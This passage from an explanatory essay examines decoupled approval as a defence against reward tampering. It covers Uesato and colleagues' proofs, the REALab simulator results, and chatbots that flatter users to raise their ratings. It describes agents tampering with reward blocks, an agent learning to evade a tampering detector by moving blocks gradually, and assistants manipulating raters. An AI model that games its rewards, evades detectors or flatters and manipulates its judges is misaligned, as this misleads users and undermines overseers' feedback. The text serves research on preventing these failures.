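Policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, then changes the model's parameters φ as follows:

φ ← φ + η d ∇log π(k | s).

Here η is a small step size, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more probable. A higher score moves the parameters further in that direction. Ordinary training on approval uses the same formula with k = a.

The average update, leaving out η, has two parts:

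E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)].

The part with δ is what training would do with an uninfluenced judge. In the part with c, the shift depends on a, which is independent of k, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]. And the average of ∇log π(k | s) is zero:

Σₖ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

No update can make every reply more probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. The shift therefore has no effect on average. When k = a, the average doesn't split in this way, and training favours whichever replies shift the score upwards.

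In the business-plan example, ordinary training gives candour a 3 and flattery a 6, but 5 of flattery's points come from the user's mood. Under decoupling, suppose that the sent reply is flattering with probability p, and that flattery lifts the user's mood enough to add 5 points to whatever they judge next. If the separate reply k is candid, it then averages 3 + 5p, and if it is flattering, it averages 1 + 5p, so candour leads by 2 points however often the chatbot flatters.

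The mood effect cancels only on average. A user who has just been flattered gives a flattering k a 6, while a user who has just read a candid reply gives a candid k a 3, so a few ratings can easily favor the wrong reply. Side-by-side comparisons also cancel this kind of effect, so decoupling is more useful where users rate one reply at a time.

### When flattery and judgement coincide

Independent sampling can also fail to protect a learner that pools scores over time. Besides policy gradients, Uesato and colleagues adapted Q-learning, which they tested on a small problem with two actions. The desired action deserved a score of 1 and the tampering action deserved 0, but taking the tampering action added 10 to the next score. With a simple decoupled version of Q-learning, the agent reliably preferred the desired action in only 15 of 100 runs. Whenever the policy favoured the tampering action,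 the agent took it and submitted it for judgement more often, so high scores coincided with judgements of that action. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to scores for actions that the agent rarely submitted, and the corrected version succeeded in 98 of 100 runs.

A chatbot company could make the same mistake by training a reward model on ratings pooled from several versions of its product. Suppose that one version flatters 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, that they supply equal amounts of data, and that flattery again adds 5 to the next score. Within each version, the candid replies that users judge score 2 points higher on average than the flattering ones. But in the pooled data, most judgements of flattery come from users of the flattering version, who are in a better mood, so flattering replies average 5.1 and candid ones 3.9. The company would have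 to compare scores within each version or use a correction like the one for Q-learning.

### What happened in REALab

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot show tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator without such a channel. It represents the score as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can change by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block changes a single score, while moving the other changes every later score.

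In the main task, an agent has limited time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple is worth 10, but it lies behind a door that the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. For the approval-based agents, Uesato and colleagues replaced the human judge with a network that had learned the task from secure rewards. This judge did not penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the agent's received score ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

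| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

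The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is presumably accidental. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised tampering 72 percentage points above that baseline. With policy gradients, myopic approval removed 60 of those points and decoupling removed the other 12. With Q-learning, myopic approval removed 52 and decoupling another 14.

Myopia thus seems to account for most of the reduction in tampering, although the myopic agents also differed from the ordinary one in learning from approval instead of rewards. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The myopic approval agent had no incentive to create opportunities to tamper, but it took the ones it came across. It collected apples until its route happened to take it past a block, threw or carried the block to raise its score, and then returned to the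 task. The decoupled agent ignored the blocks even when it was close to them.

Each result averages only two training runs, but the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the effect of decoupling on tampering is probably real. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is too small to draw a conclusion from. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems in which tampering could shift the scores by large amounts. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80 per cent of its judge's return in every problem, compared with 35 per cent of problems for the ordinary approval agent.

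Penalizing tampering directly worked badly. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The simulated booking assistant similarly learned a form of manipulation that its filter missed. Uesato and colleagues still recommend combining detection with decoupling, since a penalty can discourage known forms of tampering while decoupling avoids reinforcing other forms.

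In another task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, decoupling made no visible difference. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes. The judge in this task had itself learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep tampering rare.

Uesato and colleagues warn against extrapolating too far from myopia's success, because its effect probably depends on the task and on how much a single action can do. The rates also depend partly on the layout of the room. Kumar and colleagues report moving the blocks closer to the apples or further away in several experiments because they had to adjust how hard tampering was. An agent could also complete every task without noticing the blocks.

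A chatbot's task is to talk to the person who rates it, so every reply can influence that person's judgment, as if a block lay beside every apple. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires talking to the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects. A short horizon would therefore probably protect users less than it protected the blocks, which makes some form of decoupling more desirable in chat.

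### When flattery raises only flattery's score

The proof assumes that the sent reply shifts every score by the same amount, whichever reply is being judged. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically when the same action is being judged.

Flattery could easily work this way. Someone who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant may not become more generous in general, but may find praise more credible. Suppose that sent flattery adds 5 to the score of a flattering k and nothing to a candid one. A candid k still averages 3. A flattering k averages

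1 + 5p,

which exceeds 3 once p is greater than 0.4. If the chatbot flatters 20 per cent of the time, judged flattery averages 2, and training makes it rarer. If the chatbot flatters 60 per cent of the time, judged flattery averages 4, and training makes it more common, which raises p and strengthens the effect. Decoupling still helps here, because ordinary training would give flattery a 6 at any value of p. But whether it helps enough depends on how the model behaves at the start.

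Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee might survive if the model rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to future work. The calculation supports that idea for effects that wear off quickly, but longer-lasting effects lower the threshold. If a single flattering reply gives the user a taste for praise that lasts for five judgements, the probability that it affects a given judgement is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which passes 0.4 when p is about 0.1. A chatbot that flattered in one reply out of ten could then drift towards flattering all the time.

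The REALab experiments hardly tested this problem. According to Kumar and colleagues, the blocks could shift feedback at one step or add a constant to all later feedback, but they could not permanently raise it for particular actions. The researchers consider a method's failure in the simulator a serious worry, but say that a method that succeeds there may still fail in the real world. Their real-world examples include subtler effects on people, such as persuading users not to trust sources that would criticize the system. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the owner of a weak business plan that critics are just jealous, which would lower the scores of candid replies and raise those of flattering ones.

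### Judging a reply means reading it

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, who also worked at DeepMind, explains the method with the example of an assistant that stores its user's satisfaction ratings in a file. Ordinary training rewards the assistant for overwriting the file with perfect scores. Under decoupling, the user evaluates a proposal to overwrite the file while the file is still intact. The user only has to notice that overwriting it wouldn't help with anything they want done, even if they don't recognize it as tampering.

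This works because asking about overwriting a file is different from doing it. With a persuasive message, the difference nearly disappears, because a judge has to read k to score it, and reading is how a message persuades. Uesato and colleagues do not discuss chatbots, but it seems to follow that decoupling can remove the influence of the sent reply but not the persuasive force of k itself. If the user judges k, and reading a flattering k adds 5 points, it gets a 6 and beats the candid reply's 3, even if the chatbot sampled k independently of the reply it sent.

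A developer could weaken this effect by labelling k as a draft that the chatbot did not send. In the example, the label would have to cut the boost from 5 points to less than 2 for candour to score higher. Alternatively, as in Christiano's scheme, the judge could read a description of k, such as "praises the plan and does not mention tax". A description would flatter much less, but someone would have to make sure it was accurate, and it would be a poor basis for judging a computer program or a carefully worded letter.

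Decoupling also doesn't correct approval that is wrong from the start. Uesato and colleagues assume a judge who knows the task well enough to give accurate approval that takes long-term effects into account. The gameable users in the therapy simulation would not meet that assumption, because they would also approve of a separately sampled reply that encouraged a relapse.

Shah adds that, even with a perfect judge, decoupling only stops training from reinforcing a harmful action, and the agent may already have taken that action while exploring. Each REALab episode started afresh, which undid any tampering, but in the real world there may be no way to reset. Shah thinks this risk is probably acceptable when each action has a small effect and only many together do harm. Most flattery may be like that, but a single reply that persuades someone to stop taking their medication can do harm on its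 own.

### Who should judge the second reply?

The same user is the obvious candidate to judge the separate reply, because they know what they meant and what they need. They may also have learned from the sent reply. If it pointed out that their business plan left out tax, they can now see that a flattering draft ignores the problem. This also breaks the assumption of an equal shift, but in a useful direction.

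Asking for approval of a separate reply takes more of the user's time, because someone who came for one answer has to read another that they may not want. A user who rarely rates the first reply will presumably rate the second even less often. To take less of users' time, a developer could ask after only a small sample of messages. The two replies will also often be alike, since they come from the same policy. A chatbot that flatters nine times out of ten will flatter in both replies 81 per cent of the time, so the user will usually be judging something close to what they have just read.

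Users' reactions would also lose some of their value. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupled approval may be harder to give, because the judge has to imagine the results of an action that nobody took. A programmer who has run the code in reply a knows whether it works, but would also have to run the code in reply k to judge it equally well.

If a different user scores k, the sent reply a cannot affect the score because that user has not read it, and any flattery in k is about someone else's plan. A randomly chosen judge would also be unlikely to share a gameable user's taste for harmful encouragement. But the judge would need to read a stranger's private conversation and would have little reason to do so without payment. The judge may also have been talking to the same chatbot for months, and its earlier replies could have given them a taste for its style that would still affect the score.

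If an outside rater never sees a and has no contact with the user, there is no need to sample a second reply. Nothing that a does to the user can affect the rater, so the developer might as well have the rater score a itself. Bandit RLHF with hired raters is already decoupled in this sense, though raters still cost money and a reply can still persuade them. Kumar and colleagues similarly point out that training on data from before the model acts leaves it little or no opportunity to tamper. They expect developers to alternate between collecting data and training, which brings the opportunity back.

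A language model could judge k more cheaply than a person, and it has no mood to improve. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a model revise replies either with a user's feedback or from the conversation alone, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Replacing the user with a model would therefore remove one source of influence but also lose some information about what the user wanted.

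### No test on language models

No published work appears to have tested decoupled approval on a language model. The evidence comes from agents that collect apples and from small artificial problems, all with simulated judges. Even in these simple settings, training took roughly 100 million steps, which would require far more judgements than people could supply. However, Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

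A simulated test on chatbots would be fairly easy to run. In most of Williams and colleagues' settings, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user, and each rating was the average of the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Rating a second reply would take one more run of that model. Researchers could train one chatbot on the simulated user's ratings of the sent reply, another on the same user's ratings of a separate reply, and a third on ratings of the separate reply by a fresh copy that had not read the sent one.

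An experiment would probably be more informative with action advice than with therapy talk, where gameable users would reward encouragement in either reply. But a language model playing a user may respond to flattery quite differently from a person, so only a study with real people could measure how much a message still influences them when they read it as a draft.
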